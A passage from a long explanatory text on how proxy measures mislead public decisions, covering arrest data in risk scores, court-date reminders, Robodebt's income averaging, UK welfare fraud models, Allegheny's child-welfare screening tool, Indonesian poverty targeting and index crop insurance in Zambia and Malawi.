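People who defend these tools often suggest counting only arrests for violent crime, because police have less discretion over whether to arrest someone for a stabbing than for cannabis possession. In *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) tested this idea on about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 US states recorded between 2007 and 2016. They kept incidents with one victim and one offender, each recorded as Black or white, and calculated how often police made an arrest.

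| Offence | White offenders arrested | Black offenders arrested |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |

These differences run the opposite way from those for drugs, and geography explains much of them. Police made an arrest in 26% of simple assaults in Memphis, where 89% of the offenders were Black, and in 54% in and around Nashville, where 57% of the offenders were Black. Within each area, Black and white offenders had similar chances of arrest. A tool trained on records from both areas would therefore tend to underestimate the risk from people of either race in Memphis.

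Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put less effort into cases with Black victims, and that communities with reason to distrust the police may cooperate less. If so, the same neighbourhood can have too much policing of drugs and too little protection from assault, and a single correction for "biased arrests" can't fix both.

The study can't isolate the effect of race itself. When the researchers allowed for the circumstances of each crime, the remaining association with the offender's race was mostly small, and its direction depended on which incidents they included. The data also mostly count Hispanic people as white and omit unreported crimes.

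Victim surveys partly fill that last gap and give the best evidence for the defenders' side. *Race and Ethnicity of Violent Crime Offenders and Arrestees, 2018* (Beck, 2021) compared arrests with victims' descriptions of their attackers. For rape, robbery and aggravated assault together, Black people were 36% of the offenders whom victims described and 36% of the people arrested. White people were 44% of the offenders described and 39% of those arrested, a difference that could be due to chance. The match was weaker for Hispanic people, who were 12% of offenders in crimes reported to the police but 21% of those arrested, although victims may not always have recognised an attacker as Hispanic.

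Matching shares show that serious violent arrests are roughly balanced between Black and white people nationally. They don't show that arrests capture most offending, and for some crimes arrests capture very little. In 2024, victims reported 24% of rapes and sexual assaults to the police, 73% of robberies, 69% of aggravated assaults and 40% of simple assaults, according to the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Key Findings from the 2024 NCVS*. Multiplying these by the overall arrest rates in the 16 states gives a rough idea of how many crimes lead to an arrest: about 6% for rape, 18% for robbery, 20% for simple assault and 35% for aggravated assault. (The years and definitions differ, so only the large differences mean much.)

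Murder arrests are the best of these proxies because they are fairly complete and fairly even between the two races, but murder is too rare to be much use in training a general risk score. Aggravated assault arrests are the next most complete. Rape arrests are even between the races but miss nearly all offenders, so a low score for violent re-arrest is poor evidence that a sex offender is safe. An "arrest for violent crime" label still avoids the worst distortions from drug enforcement, and in the Harris County study the violent-arrest score had a smaller racial gap than the score for any arrest (4.7% versus 7.1%).

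### What a missed hearing records

Courts record the same "failure to appear" for a defendant who has left the state, one who forgot the date, and one whose bus didn't come, though the term suggests flight. In many places the record also depends on the judge, who may excuse someone who was ill. *End-to-End Optimization and Learning of Fair Court Schedules* (2024) reports that poverty is the factor most consistently associated with missed hearings, and that courts usually give defendants' schedules the least priority when they set dates.

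Text reminders offer a way to find out why people miss hearings, because a reminder may help someone who has forgotten but won't stop someone who intends to disappear. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Reminders Reduce Incarceration for Missed Court Dates*, ran a randomised trial with 5,709 clients of the public defender in Santa Clara County, California. About half got texts seven days, three days and one day before each hearing, and the rest got none.

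| Outcome | No reminders | Reminders |
|---|---|---|
| Arrest warrant for missing the first hearing | 12.1% | 9.7% |
| At least one such warrant during the trial | 20.7% | 17.6% |
| Jailed because of a missed hearing | 6.2% | 4.8% |

Reminders prevented about a fifth of the warrants at first hearings, or about one for every 40 clients, and cost roughly 60 cents a case. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction is 0.9 to 4.1 percentage points, so the effect is probably real but could be fairly small.

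Text reminders could therefore prevent at least some of what the court recorded as failure to appear. The remaining four-fifths weren't necessarily attempts to flee. Some people may have needed a lift, a babysitter or a day off work, which a reminder doesn't provide, and some texts went to wrong numbers. We can't tell from the reminder trial how many hearings were missed for each of these reasons.

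Earlier trials had mixed results. Two large ones reduced missed hearings by 26% and 39%, but they covered only minor offences. Two others found smaller reductions, and a trial with 946 defendants found slightly more warrants among those who got texts, but all three results could have been due to chance. One of the two successful trials found no clear effect on jail bookings. Santa Clara's clients included people charged with felonies, which makes its result more relevant to decisions about detention.

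The trial also affects how a judge should interpret a high score for missing court. If a defendant's chance of appearing depends on whether the court sends a text, the score partly measures how well the court reminds defendants. Jail makes very little sense for people who are likely to forget a hearing, though it makes some sense for those who are likely to flee. Yet a missed hearing also raises the person's score for a new arrest, as if it were evidence of criminality.

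Unequal policing also matters here. Police seldom go looking for people with these warrants and usually find them during an unrelated encounter, such as a traffic stop. Two people who miss the same kind of hearing for the same reason may therefore have very different chances of going to jail, depending on how often police stop them.

### Closed cases and fair hearings

Courts also measure their own work. The clearance rate is the number of cases a court closes in a period divided by the number that come in, and a rate below 100% means the backlog is growing. Time to disposal is how long cases take from filing to closure. The National Center for State Courts, which advises American courts on management, recommends both, along with a survey of court users on whether they were treated fairly.

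The survey matters because people may find a fast court unfair or a slow one fair. In *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), the psychologist Tom Tyler found that people in Chicago judged their dealings with police and courts largely by whether they could tell their side, whether officials seemed neutral and whether officials treated them with respect. Winning mattered less than one might expect. Researchers call this kind of fairness procedural justice. E. Allan Lind and colleagues reported in the same year that the actual length and cost of injury lawsuits had little to do with how fair the litigants thought they were. Delay beyond what litigants had expected mattered more.

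The difference is clearest in civil cases, where many people never take part. In Los Angeles, defendants respond to only 6% of debt collection cases, according to *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026). If a defendant doesn't respond, the creditor can ask for a default judgment, a win without a contest. Court staff review as many as 30,000 of these requests a year, checking each against more than a dozen legal requirements in an average of four minutes. That takes up to 2,000 hours, about one person's working year.

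A default judgment counts as a closed case, usually a quick one. If a court persuaded more defendants to respond, more of them would be heard, but more cases would need hearings, so the court's clearance rate would probably fall and its time to disposal would probably rise. A survey in the courthouse would also miss the defendants who stayed away.

Household surveys can find legal problems that court records miss. For *The Justice Gap* (2022), the Legal Services Corporation, which funds civil legal aid in the United States, surveyed Americans on low incomes. About three-quarters of their households had faced at least one civil legal problem in the past year, and they got no legal help, or not enough, for 92% of the problems that substantially affected them. Many such problems never become court cases, so a court could close every case on time and still leave them unresolved.

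Court measures match people's experience more closely when delay itself harms people. A defendant jailed awaiting trial loses more with every week, and so may a tenant waiting for an order to fix the heating. Missed hearings waste court time and add to delays, so a text reminder that gets a defendant to court can help the case finish sooner and keep the defendant out of jail.

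## What happens when welfare agencies optimise for recovered money, flagged claims or predicted risk?

From 2015 to 2019 an Australian welfare agency treated people's silence as proof of debt and billed them itself, whereas a creditor in Los Angeles has to ask a court for a default judgment. Under this programme, later known as Robodebt, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, according to the Federal Court judge Beach (2026) in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. That is an average of about A$4,070 each. Officials judged the programme by how many cases they reviewed and how much money they saved, and both figures initially looked excellent.

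### How averaging invented debts

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, so that people get help when their earnings are low. The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, had the earnings that recipients reported each fortnight, but the tax office had only what employers had paid them over a longer period, often the whole tax year.

A royal commission, a type of public inquiry with strong legal powers, investigated the programme and reported in 2023. According to its overview, which the legal blog barnoldlaw reproduces in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), the department asked people to go online to explain any difference between the two records. If someone didn't reply, couldn't explain the difference or agreed that the employer's total was right, the computer spread that total evenly over the period and recalculated the benefit.

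Let $Y$ be a person's pay for the year, $y_t$ the income they reported for fortnight $t$, and $r$ the amount by which a given income reduces a payment. For someone whose employer reported a full year, the debt was roughly

$$\sum_{t \in B}\left[\,r\!\left(\frac{Y}{26}\right) - r(y_t)\right],$$

where $B$ is the set of fortnights in which the person received benefit.

Suppose, to simplify the real rules, that the first A$100 of income in a fortnight doesn't affect the benefit and each further dollar reduces it by 50 cents. Mia earns A$1,500 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and spends the other 13 fortnights on benefit with no income. She reports this correctly and owes nothing. But the computer averages her A$19,500 pay over the whole year, which gives A$750 a fortnight, and calculates that each payment was too high by A$325, half of the A$650 above the A$100 threshold. Over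 13 fortnights, the false debt comes to A$4,225. The department also charged a 10% penalty, which would bring the bill to about A$4,650.

Suppose Tom earns A$750 in every fortnight of the year, claims benefit for the same 13 fortnights as Mia and reports no income. The department really has overpaid him by A$4,225. The tax office has A$19,500 on file for each of them, so they get the same bill. No calculation based only on the annual total and a report of no income can distinguish Tom from Mia.

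Hardly any recipients had the steady earnings that would have made averaging mostly harmless. The social policy researcher Peter Whiteford analysed government data for the commission and reported the results in The Conversation, in *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*. Among recipients with earnings, fewer than 3% of those on youth payments and about 5% of those on the main unemployment benefit had a stable income over the year. Most of the others had periods when their income differed from their average by more than A$200 a fortnight. Deanna Amato, whose test case led the government to admit in 2019 that the debts were unlawful, was in a similar position to Mia. She had worked full time for the first half of the tax year and claimed a student benefit only after she stopped.

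### From a reason to check to a reason to charge

The department had compared tax and benefit records for years before Robodebt. Staff used to pick about 20,000 files a year with large discrepancies and strong signs of overpayment. They used the annual income total to decide which files to check, then contacted the person and, if necessary, the employer to find out whether there was a debt.

In 2015 the government adopted a package of measures that it expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly by matching income records. The initial plan was to review 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years. The planners seem to have assumed that a huge number of discrepancies meant a lot of debt. The commission pointed out that a discrepancy doesn't necessarily mean an overpayment, and that the files staff had already reviewed had probably yielded most of the money. Staff had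 chosen those files because they looked the worst, so the results were a poor guide to what the rest would bring in.

Savings on that scale depended on keeping staff out of the process. The department left its compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. Recipients had to show what they had earned up to five years earlier, though the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed, and some letters went to addresses that people had left years before.

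In pilots in 2015, only about 40% of people made contact. In Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, the commission calls this alarming because it meant that about 60% of the planned reviews would probably end in inaccurate debts. The department still expanded the scheme in September 2016, from a trial with about 1,000 people to 20,000 letters a week. By late January 2017, it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those in the online system. As with the hang-ups in the bank's call log, a failure to respond improved the score, because a person who never saw the letter was counted as a completed review and a saving.

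The commission found that decision-makers measured success by these two numbers. During 2016 senior managers told the minister about unprecedented numbers of reviews and the resulting savings, but left out the problems that staff had reported. Annual income was a bad proxy for fortnightly income whatever the target, but the pressure to save money made it far more harmful by giving the department a reason to remove the checks that had caught mistakes.

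### Why the programme lasted four years

Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, warned in late 2014 that averaging might not comply with the law. The March 2015 proposal to Cabinet didn't mention averaging and falsely stated that how officials assessed income would not change.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) examined the conduct of six people whom the royal commission had referred to it. It found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, intentionally misled Social Services officials while they prepared the proposal. It also found that Serena Wilson of Social Services intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigated Robodebt in 2017. It called both cases serious corrupt conduct but did not refer either for prosecution, because there was too little evidence admissible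 in a criminal court. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four, including Scott Morrison, the minister in 2015 and later prime minister.

The Ombudsman concluded in April 2017 that the system followed the law. The department kept using it, even though an appeals tribunal repeatedly decided that averaging couldn't prove a debt. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, two months after the Solicitor-General advised that aspects of it were unlawful.

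By then the department had taken money from people's benefits and tax refunds and sent debt collectors after them. The commission heard from the mothers of two young men who died by suicide after the department claimed debts from them, and it learned of a third death that appeared to result from a letter. The prime minister read out the commission's accounts at the press conference on its report, recorded in *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*. Running the programme and winding it back had cost about A$971 million, while the programme had saved about A$406 million. The government therefore lost A$565 million on a measure adopted to save money, not counting the harm to the wider economy and society.

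### Paying people back

The government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled the debts. Services Australia's *Robodebt class action settlement* dates most of the refunds to late 2020. The agency paid out a first settlement of A$112 million in September 2022. This worked much like interest on the money it had taken.

The royal commission then published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants had not seen when they settled. The claimants went back to court, now alleging that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been reckless about it. On 23 June 2026 Beach approved a second settlement of up to A$475 million in compensation, plus legal and administrative costs. About 125,000 claimants had registered, according to Garbutt-Young's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*.

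People who repaid money they didn't owe can take a fixed A$1,750 without proving any loss. People who repaid nothing, or who turned out to owe at least as much as the department had collected from them, can take a fixed A$1,000 only if they show that the demand harmed them. Averaging was not a lawful way to establish a debt, even when people did owe money. Claimants can instead ask for an individual assessment, with up to A$50,000 for a recognised psychiatric illness. People who became ill because the debt contributed to the death of someone close to them can also claim. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, updated in October 2026, the claimants' lawyers expected to make the fixed payments between that month and March 2027 and to start paying individual claims in mid-2028.

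The settlement requires measuring people's experience after the event, which is hard to do well. One claimant objected that many people had been too poor to see a doctor at the time, so they have no medical evidence of how the debt affected them. Others objected that people who received a frightening letter but no unlawful debt get nothing. Beach still found the settlement fair, partly because the money is finite. That is reasonable for a compromise, but the payments will be a poor guide to the total harm.

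The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. It said the government should test new programmes on the people they are for, consult frontline staff while designing them, and consider setting up a body to audit automated decisions for fairness and ease of use.

### Fraud and honest mistakes in Britain

Robodebt used a fixed rule to decide who owed money. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions uses machine learning to choose which claims its staff should examine. One model scores requests for an advance on Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, and flags risky ones for an employee to check. An advance is a loan to someone who can't wait the five weeks or so until the first payment.

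The department introduced the model to prevent fraud, but the label also counted honest mistakes. Suppose two groups each make 1,000 claims, including 20 fraudulent ones. The first group also makes 20 honest mistakes, and the second, many of whom find the form hard to read, makes 60. The labelled problem rate is then 4% in the first group and 8% in the second. A model that predicts the label accurately will rate the second group as twice as risky, though both groups commit fraud equally often. If the model flagged every faulty claim, half of the flagged claims from the first group would be fraudulent, but only a quarter of those from the second.

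This label suits a system for preventing wrong payments, because an overpayment costs taxpayers the same whether the claimant lied or ticked the wrong box, but it is a poor label for finding fraudsters. Mistakes and fraud also call for different responses, since a clearer form can prevent a mistake but won't deter someone using a stolen identity.

In 2023 the National Audit Office reported that the department had limited ability to test whether its models treated groups unfairly, partly because many claimants don't answer optional questions about themselves. The department did a fairness analysis in February 2024, which the Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained under freedom of information law. That December, The Guardian reported that the analysis had found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality in whom the model wrongly selected.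 The analysis didn't cover race, sex, religion or pregnancy. The department blacked out which age groups and nationalities were wrongly selected more often, saying fraudsters could use the information.

The department replied that the results raised no immediate concerns about discrimination or unfair treatment, because an employee makes the final decision after looking at all the available information. It considered the model a reasonable and proportionate response to losses of about £8 billion a year, a figure that also combines fraud with error.

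A disparity doesn't prove that the model is unfair, since some groups may submit more faulty claims. But the reply about human decisions addresses only part of the complaint. An employee can stop the department from wrongly refusing an advance but can't undo the delay caused by the check, and people ask for advances because they have no money now. To judge how the model affects claimants, the department would have to record how long honest people waited after it flagged them and how they managed in the meantime.

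A separate tool for housing benefit shows how much a model's performance can drop after a trial. The campaign group Big Brother Watch obtained figures showing that 64% of the claims the tool flagged as high risk in a pilot were indeed incorrect. Over the following three years the figure was between 34% and 37%, so officials checked more than 200,000 people whose claims turned out to be correct. A hit rate of one in three may still be much better than picking claims at random. Whether it justifies the checks depends on the burden each one places on the department and the claimant. Anyone weighing that burden using the pilot's figure would have expected the checks to find nearly twice as many incorrect claims as they did.

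### Predicting which children will enter foster care

In August 2016 Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, began using the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. When somebody calls the county's hotline to report child abuse or neglect, a worker decides whether to send an investigator. The tool uses the county's existing records to give the family a score from 1 to 20.

The first version predicted how likely the county was to place a child in foster care within two years if it investigated, and how likely another call about the child was within two years if it didn't. The county later dropped the second prediction. Neither outcome directly measures abuse, because a call depends on who is watching the family, and foster care is a decision by the agency and a judge. Placement data therefore partly reflect the agency's own past choices.

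The county has a serious case for using the tool. Hotline workers had to decide quickly, with more records than they could read, and they sometimes screened out children in great danger and sent investigators to families who didn't need them. An outside evaluation in 2019, by Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and Lea Prince of Stanford, found that the tool made screening modestly better at identifying children who needed further help. The tool's developers also compared its scores with hospital records, and reported in 2020 that children with high scores were much more likely to have been treated for injuries. This is better evidence than a test against foster care placements, because an injury doesn't depend on a caseworker's decision, but it doesn't show that an investigation helps the child.

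### What the hotline workers changed

Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues (2022) compared workers' decisions with those that would have followed from the score alone. The score alone would have produced a 20% disparity between the rates at which the county investigated reports about Black and white children. Workers reduced it to 9%. In interviews, workers described looking at the whole situation and adjusting for things the tool handles badly. For example, they know what the caller has alleged, which the tool doesn't take into account.

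County officials told the Associated Press that this comparison was hypothetical, because the tool has never made decisions on its own. They have a point. Researchers have to choose the score above which the county would investigate, and a different cut-off would give a different disparity. A smaller disparity also doesn't necessarily mean more accurate decisions. Nobody knows how many Black and white children were in danger, so the 11-point reduction could include both needless investigations that workers avoided and necessary ones they missed. The study's results on accuracy were mixed.

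Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) had a cleaner test because a technical fault had caused the tool to show some wrong scores. Workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, so they were evidently using information of their own. They did this even though they couldn't see the correct score and sometimes needed a supervisor's approval to override the one shown.

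The hotline workers did better than the doctors in the hospital cost study, probably because hotline workers consider every call, whatever its score. Employees who see only flagged cases, as British benefits officers do when checking advances, can clear innocent people but can't find the people the model missed.

### Families in the county's records

The county also points to the consultation it held while developing the tool. Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, examined how official documents recorded public participation in three American projects. Eight of the documents, dated between 2014 and 2024, were about Allegheny's tool. They coded each document for who appears as a speaker, which words describe what people contributed, how the agency explains its decisions, where the public appears, and what is missing.

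One county document describes community engagement as a priority and lists six meetings about the project, but doesn't record what anyone said at them. The county's process evaluation names agency staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge as participants. Pandey and Saxena found no document that lists families whose data is in the tool as participants. The evaluation does report that people at the meetings discussed whether the tool would collect new data, and that presenters replied that the county already had all the data.

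In workshops held elsewhere, which Anna Brown and colleagues described in 2019, parents had raised a more basic objection to a system that treats being poor as a sign of being a bad parent. Pandey and Saxena found no mention of this objection in the official documents, even as one the county had considered and rejected. The ethical review that the county commissioned focused mainly on whether the tool was accurate, and concluded that it was "hard to conceive of an ethical argument" against using the most accurate one. But a tool can predict foster care accurately because poor families lose their children more often, and in that case its accuracy doesn't show whether they should.

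Pandey and Saxena call this a "legibility trap". An agency has to record participation in formats it can process, such as attendance figures and coded comments, and a demand not to build the system at all doesn't fit those formats. In effect, the number of meetings becomes a proxy for whether people had any influence.

Their method shows what the county wrote down, which may differ from what it heard. All eight Allegheny documents come from the county or people who worked with it, so the evidence of what families thought comes from Brown's study. Two of the tool's developers co-wrote that study, so people close to the project knew about the objection. The official record still contains no answer to it, which is a failing. A parent who wants to know why the county thinks poverty should count towards a risk score has no official explanation to read or appeal against.

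### An asset score or the neighbours' judgment?

Few governments have let the people affected define the outcome and then compared the result with a score. *Targeting the Poor* (2012), by Vivi Alatas, Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues, reports one such comparison, made with the Indonesian government in 640 hamlets in three provinces. The poorest households were to receive a single payment of about US$3, and the researchers randomly assigned each hamlet to one of three ways of choosing recipients.

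In the first group of hamlets, officials used a proxy means test. Surveyors recorded 49 facts about each household, such as what the house was made of, what was in it and how much schooling the members had. A formula used these facts to predict the household's consumption, and the households with the lowest predictions got the money. In the second group, villagers met and ranked every household from poorest to richest, comparing two at a time. In the third group, villagers ranked the households, and officials then used the formula to check those ranked lowest.

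Before any of this, an independent survey team had measured the consumption of a sample of households in every hamlet. The researchers counted it as an error when a household living on less than US$2 per person per day (adjusted for local prices) got nothing, or when a household above that line was paid.

The formula misclassified about 30% of households, while the villagers and the combined method each misclassified about 33%. Most of the villagers' extra errors involved households fairly close to the line. The villagers were about as good as the formula at finding the poorest households, those living on less than US$1 a day. Neither method was impressive, since the formula missed about half of the households below US$2. The researchers calculated that the choice of method would hardly change a typical programme's effect on poverty.

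People were happier with the villagers' choices. Hamlets that held meetings had about 60% fewer complaints than those that used the formula, and residents wanted fewer changes to the list of recipients. People may simply like being consulted, as Tyler's work on courts suggests, but the villagers' rankings also matched local views of poverty more closely. Before anyone chose recipients, the survey team had asked households how poor they considered themselves and their neighbours to be. The correlation with households' views of their own position was about 0.45 for the villagers' rankings and 0.34 for the formula's. With measured consumption, it was about 0.39 for the villagers' rankings and 0.45 for the formula's.

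So the formula was better at predicting consumption, as it was built to do, but the villagers' rankings were closer to what people there meant by poverty. Among households with the same consumption, the villagers tended to rank widows and people with little schooling as poorer, apparently because they considered what a household could earn as well as what it was spending. A widow who has sold her goat to buy rice may consume as much this month as a neighbour with a steady job, but most people would say she is poorer. If a government wants to help people who can't support themselves, some of the villagers' choices that were counted as errors were probably correct.

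There are good reasons not to leave every such decision to neighbours. They may dislike a family for reasons unrelated to poverty, and in a large city they may not know each other. The researchers found no sign that local leaders had steered money to their relatives, but only US$3 was at stake, so leaders had little to gain by cheating. In later work on larger Indonesian programmes, several of the same researchers found some favouritism towards leaders' families, although it was too small to do much harm.

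Fatigue caused some of the villagers' errors. The households came up in random order, and villagers ranked those early in the meeting more accurately than those near the end. A shorter meeting, or one that ranked only the households near the cut-off, might have closed much of the gap with the formula.

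## What happens to farmers when an index or an average stands in for their harvest?

Crop insurers often estimate a farmer's loss without visiting the farm. Under index insurance, the payout depends on a measurement for a whole area, such as its rainfall, the greenness of its vegetation in satellite images or its average harvest. Farmers in the same area with the same policy get the same payout, regardless of how much each of them lost.

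Insurers use an index partly because inspecting thousands of small farms can cost more than their owners could afford in premiums. The University of Maryland gives two other reasons. Insurance against actual losses gives farmers less reason to look after their crops (moral hazard). It also appeals most to the farmers most likely to lose a crop, which makes it expensive to provide (adverse selection). Neglecting a field doesn't lower the rainfall, so a rainfall index is a proxy that the farmers it pays can't easily manipulate.

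Since the 2017–18 season, Zambia's government has included index insurance in a programme that subsidises seed and fertiliser for small farmers. Columbia University's International Research Institute for Climate and Society, or IRI, helped to design a new version for 2021–22. For drought, the design adds up the rain that satellites detect during a critical part of the season and pays

$$\left(1-\frac{R-E}{T-E}\right)M,$$

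where $R$ is the rainfall, $T$ is the trigger below which payments start, $E$ is the level at which they reach their maximum, and $M$ is that maximum. Suppose the trigger is 100 millimetres, the lower level is 50 and the maximum is 2,000 kwacha. Rainfall of 80 millimetres then earns a farmer 40% of the maximum, or 800 kwacha. (The full design combines several parts of the season and scales the payouts to fit a budget.) The farmer's harvest appears nowhere in the formula.

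### When the index and the harvest disagree

Basis risk is the mismatch between what index insurance pays and what the farmer lost. *Building Farmer Resilience Through Responsible Insurance* (Aguilar Rocha, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a student project at Columbia for the Gates Foundation, describes a comparison from Ethiopia, covering 1983 to 2020, between the years when an index would have triggered payments and the years farmers remembered as bad. The table includes some of the years in each group.

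| | Index pays | Index doesn't pay |
|---|---|---|
| **Farmers report a bad year** | The insurance works (1987, 1997) | Farmers lose their crops and their premiums (1991, 1994, 2002, 2009) |
| **Farmers don't report a bad year** | Farmers get money they didn't need (2004, 2012, 2016, 2017) | Farmers pay for protection and don't need it (most other years) |

Only about half of the payout years matched what farmers expected. The index ranked some ordinary seasons ahead of some terrible ones for payouts. Needless payouts matter as well as missing ones, because they have to be funded from premiums.

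A rainfall index can fail to match a farmer's harvest even when its rainfall figures are right. It can't detect pest attacks, and it may cover the wrong weeks for the crop that was planted. The figures can also be too coarse. IRI (2023) found that satellite indices in Zambia were about twice as effective at measuring drought as at measuring excess rain. Benami, Ramanujan and Cecil (2025) estimated in *Rain check* that details of the data behind a US rainfall insurance programme may reduce payouts by tens of millions of dollars a year.

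### How a sound average can hide a disastrous year

Insurers and investors commonly judge a policy by its loss ratio, which is claims paid divided by premiums collected. A ratio of 70% means farmers get back 70 cents of each premium dollar on average, and the rest covers running costs and profit. The ratio doesn't depend on whether farmers get the money in the years when their harvests are poor.

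Suppose a farmer earns 1,000 in a normal year and 400 when the crop fails, which happens one year in five. An insurance policy costs 100 a year and pays 350 in one year out of five, so its average payout is 70 a year and its loss ratio is 70%. The table compares an index that pays in every bad year and no normal ones with an index that pays in only half of the bad years and makes its other payouts in normal years.

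| Farmer's income | No insurance | Accurate index | Index that is right half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal year, no payout | 1,000 | 900 | 900 |
| Normal year, payout | – | – | 1,250 |
| Failed crop, payout | – | 650 | 650 |
| Failed crop, no payout | 400 | – | 300 |
| Average | 880 | 850 | 850 |
| Steady income of equal value to the farmer | 833 | 843 | 807 |

The last row assumes logarithmic utility, a standard way to represent caution, in which losing a tenth of one's income hurts equally at any income. The farmer is slightly better off with the accurate index than with no insurance, even though it lowers average income by 30. The other index leaves the farmer worse off, although it has the same premium, average payout and loss ratio.

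The economist Daniel Clarke worked out the general case in *A Theory of Rational Demand for Index Insurance* (2016). People usually want more insurance the more they fear a loss. But when index insurance costs more than it pays out on average, demand rises with caution only up to a point and then falls. Extremely cautious farmers buy none, because the policy lowers their income in the worst possible year, from 400 to 300 in the example. Some farmers who decline the insurance have therefore judged it correctly, though insurers may blame ignorance or distrust for the low demand.

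There is some evidence that farmers respond to basis risk. Kodama, Miura and Sakurai (2021), in *Basis risk and low demand for weather index insurance*, measured it for individual households in rural Zambia using past rainfall on their plots. They compared each household's demand as the insurance policy's design changed over time, and found that higher basis risk reduced demand. They also concluded that minimizing basis risk may not be worth the cost.

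After a substantial drought in 2022, farmers in Zambia's national insurance programme received about a third of what they had paid in premiums, Aguilar Rocha and colleagues report. Columbia SIPA's *Building Farmer Resilience* (2026), the slides from the same project, compares the programme with other products whose loss ratios averaged 70%. Those products paid out at least twice their premiums that year. The government then reconsidered the structure of its insurance.

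Until then, the programme had looked like a success by another popular measure, the number of people insured. The World Food Programme reports that Zambia ranked first in the world in 2021 for the number of people with small-scale insurance, including a million farmers in this programme. But enrolment was automatic, and many of the farmers didn't know they were insured. Aguilar Rocha and colleagues put the share of surveyed farmers who didn't know at about 75% in one place in their slides and about 90% in another. The lower figure is safer, because they attribute it to a 2026 study by Blakeley and colleagues and give no source for the higher one. Either way, a lack of complaints would have been weak evidence that the insurance worked, since people don't complain about a missing payout from a policy they have never heard of.

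### Malawi's drought of 2015–16

Governments buy index insurance too. African Risk Capacity, an agency of the African Union with its own insurance company, sells them policies that are supposed to pay out quickly after a drought. Malawi paid US$4.7 million for a policy covering the 2015–16 season.

The insurer's model uses satellite estimates of rainfall to calculate whether a typical crop got enough water. It then estimates how many people a shortfall will affect, based on how vulnerable the population is, and what helping them would cost. Malawi would receive money if the model estimated that drought had affected more than 1.39 million people, at a cost above $58.58 million. The payout would be a share of the cost above that amount, up to $30 million.

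Malawi's president declared a state of emergency in April 2016. In May the government, with UN agencies and charities, assessed that 6.5 million people needed food aid. The model's figure was 20,594, and Malawi got no payout. The model placed all of those people in two central districts, although the assessment found the south worst affected.

African Risk Capacity (2016) explained the model's low estimate that November, when it announced a payment of about $8.1 million. It had first checked that the model had worked as intended and that the satellite data agreed with rain gauges. It then surveyed households with researchers from a university in Lilongwe. The model assumed that farmers in Malawi grew maize that takes 120 to 140 days to mature, but many had switched to a variety that takes 90 days. A crop with a shorter season has less chance to recover from a dry spell. Once the insurer corrected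 this assumption, the model's estimate rose to about two million people, enough for a payout. The insurer concluded that the model was robust but needed realistic, up-to-date inputs.

Reeves (2017) gives a much harsher account in *The wrong model for resilience*, written for ActionAid, a charity that campaigned against this kind of insurance. Reeves agrees that modelling the wrong maize was the main reason for the missing payout but argues that the model had deeper faults. It didn't allow for the previous year's floods and drought, which had left the country's grain reserve almost empty. It also left out the effect of a poor harvest on food prices, and maize cost over 60% more than the three-year average for the time of year. Even government experts who worked with the insurer had repeatedly asked for help to understand the model.

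The insurer's explanation accounts for the failure to pay, but it was generous to call the corrected result a reasonable picture of the situation on the ground, since two million is still less than a third of 6.5 million. Some of the remaining difference arises because the assessment counted everyone who couldn't get enough food, whether because of this drought, an earlier one or the price of maize, while the model was supposed to estimate only the effects of this season's drought. That limit is defensible for a drought policy, but it makes the policy least adequate when people have already used up their reserves.

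The mistake about maize should have been easy to catch by asking farmers what they had planted. Reeves reports that the insurer's own interim analysis suggested nobody caught it because the team had concentrated on making the model reproduce the effects of past droughts instead of checking that it described current farming. A good match with the past was poor evidence about 2016 because farmers had changed their seed. According to researchers in Lilongwe, 60% of the maize was by then the fast-growing kind, which government and aid agencies had been promoting.

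The correction came too late for the policy to serve its purpose. Malawi had planned to receive any payout in May and start distributing food by August, but the insurer had no procedure for reviewing a decision not to pay, and the money arrived in January 2017. It covered about 2% of the estimated $395 million cost of the response, and even the maximum payout would have covered less than 8%. Such policies are meant to cover only a small part of the cost, so most of their value comes from paying early.

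Malawi did not renew the policy the next season. Reeves would rather the money went to irrigation, social protection and a contingency fund. The insurer's record elsewhere was better. In its first year, it had paid Mauritania, Niger and Senegal $26 million for $8 million in premiums, although a few early payouts don't show whether the model triggers payouts in the right years.

Malawi had already had trouble with a different index, a national average of drought conditions. For four years, the British government and the World Bank supported a scheme that used this average to protect the country against a poor maize harvest. The scheme never paid out, despite several local droughts. If rainfall is half of normal in the south and 30% above normal in an equally large area in the north, the average is only 10% below normal, even if families in the south have lost their maize.

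### Satellites and the harvest in Madhya Pradesh

India's national crop insurance programme, Pradhan Mantri Fasal Bima Yojana, uses the average harvest in and around a farmer's own village, which is closer to what farmers care about. Officials traditionally estimated this average with crop-cutting experiments. They chose fields at random, harvested and weighed the crop from a small plot in each, and averaged the results, usually from 8 to 24 plots per crop. This was slow and expensive, and the people running the experiments could cheat.

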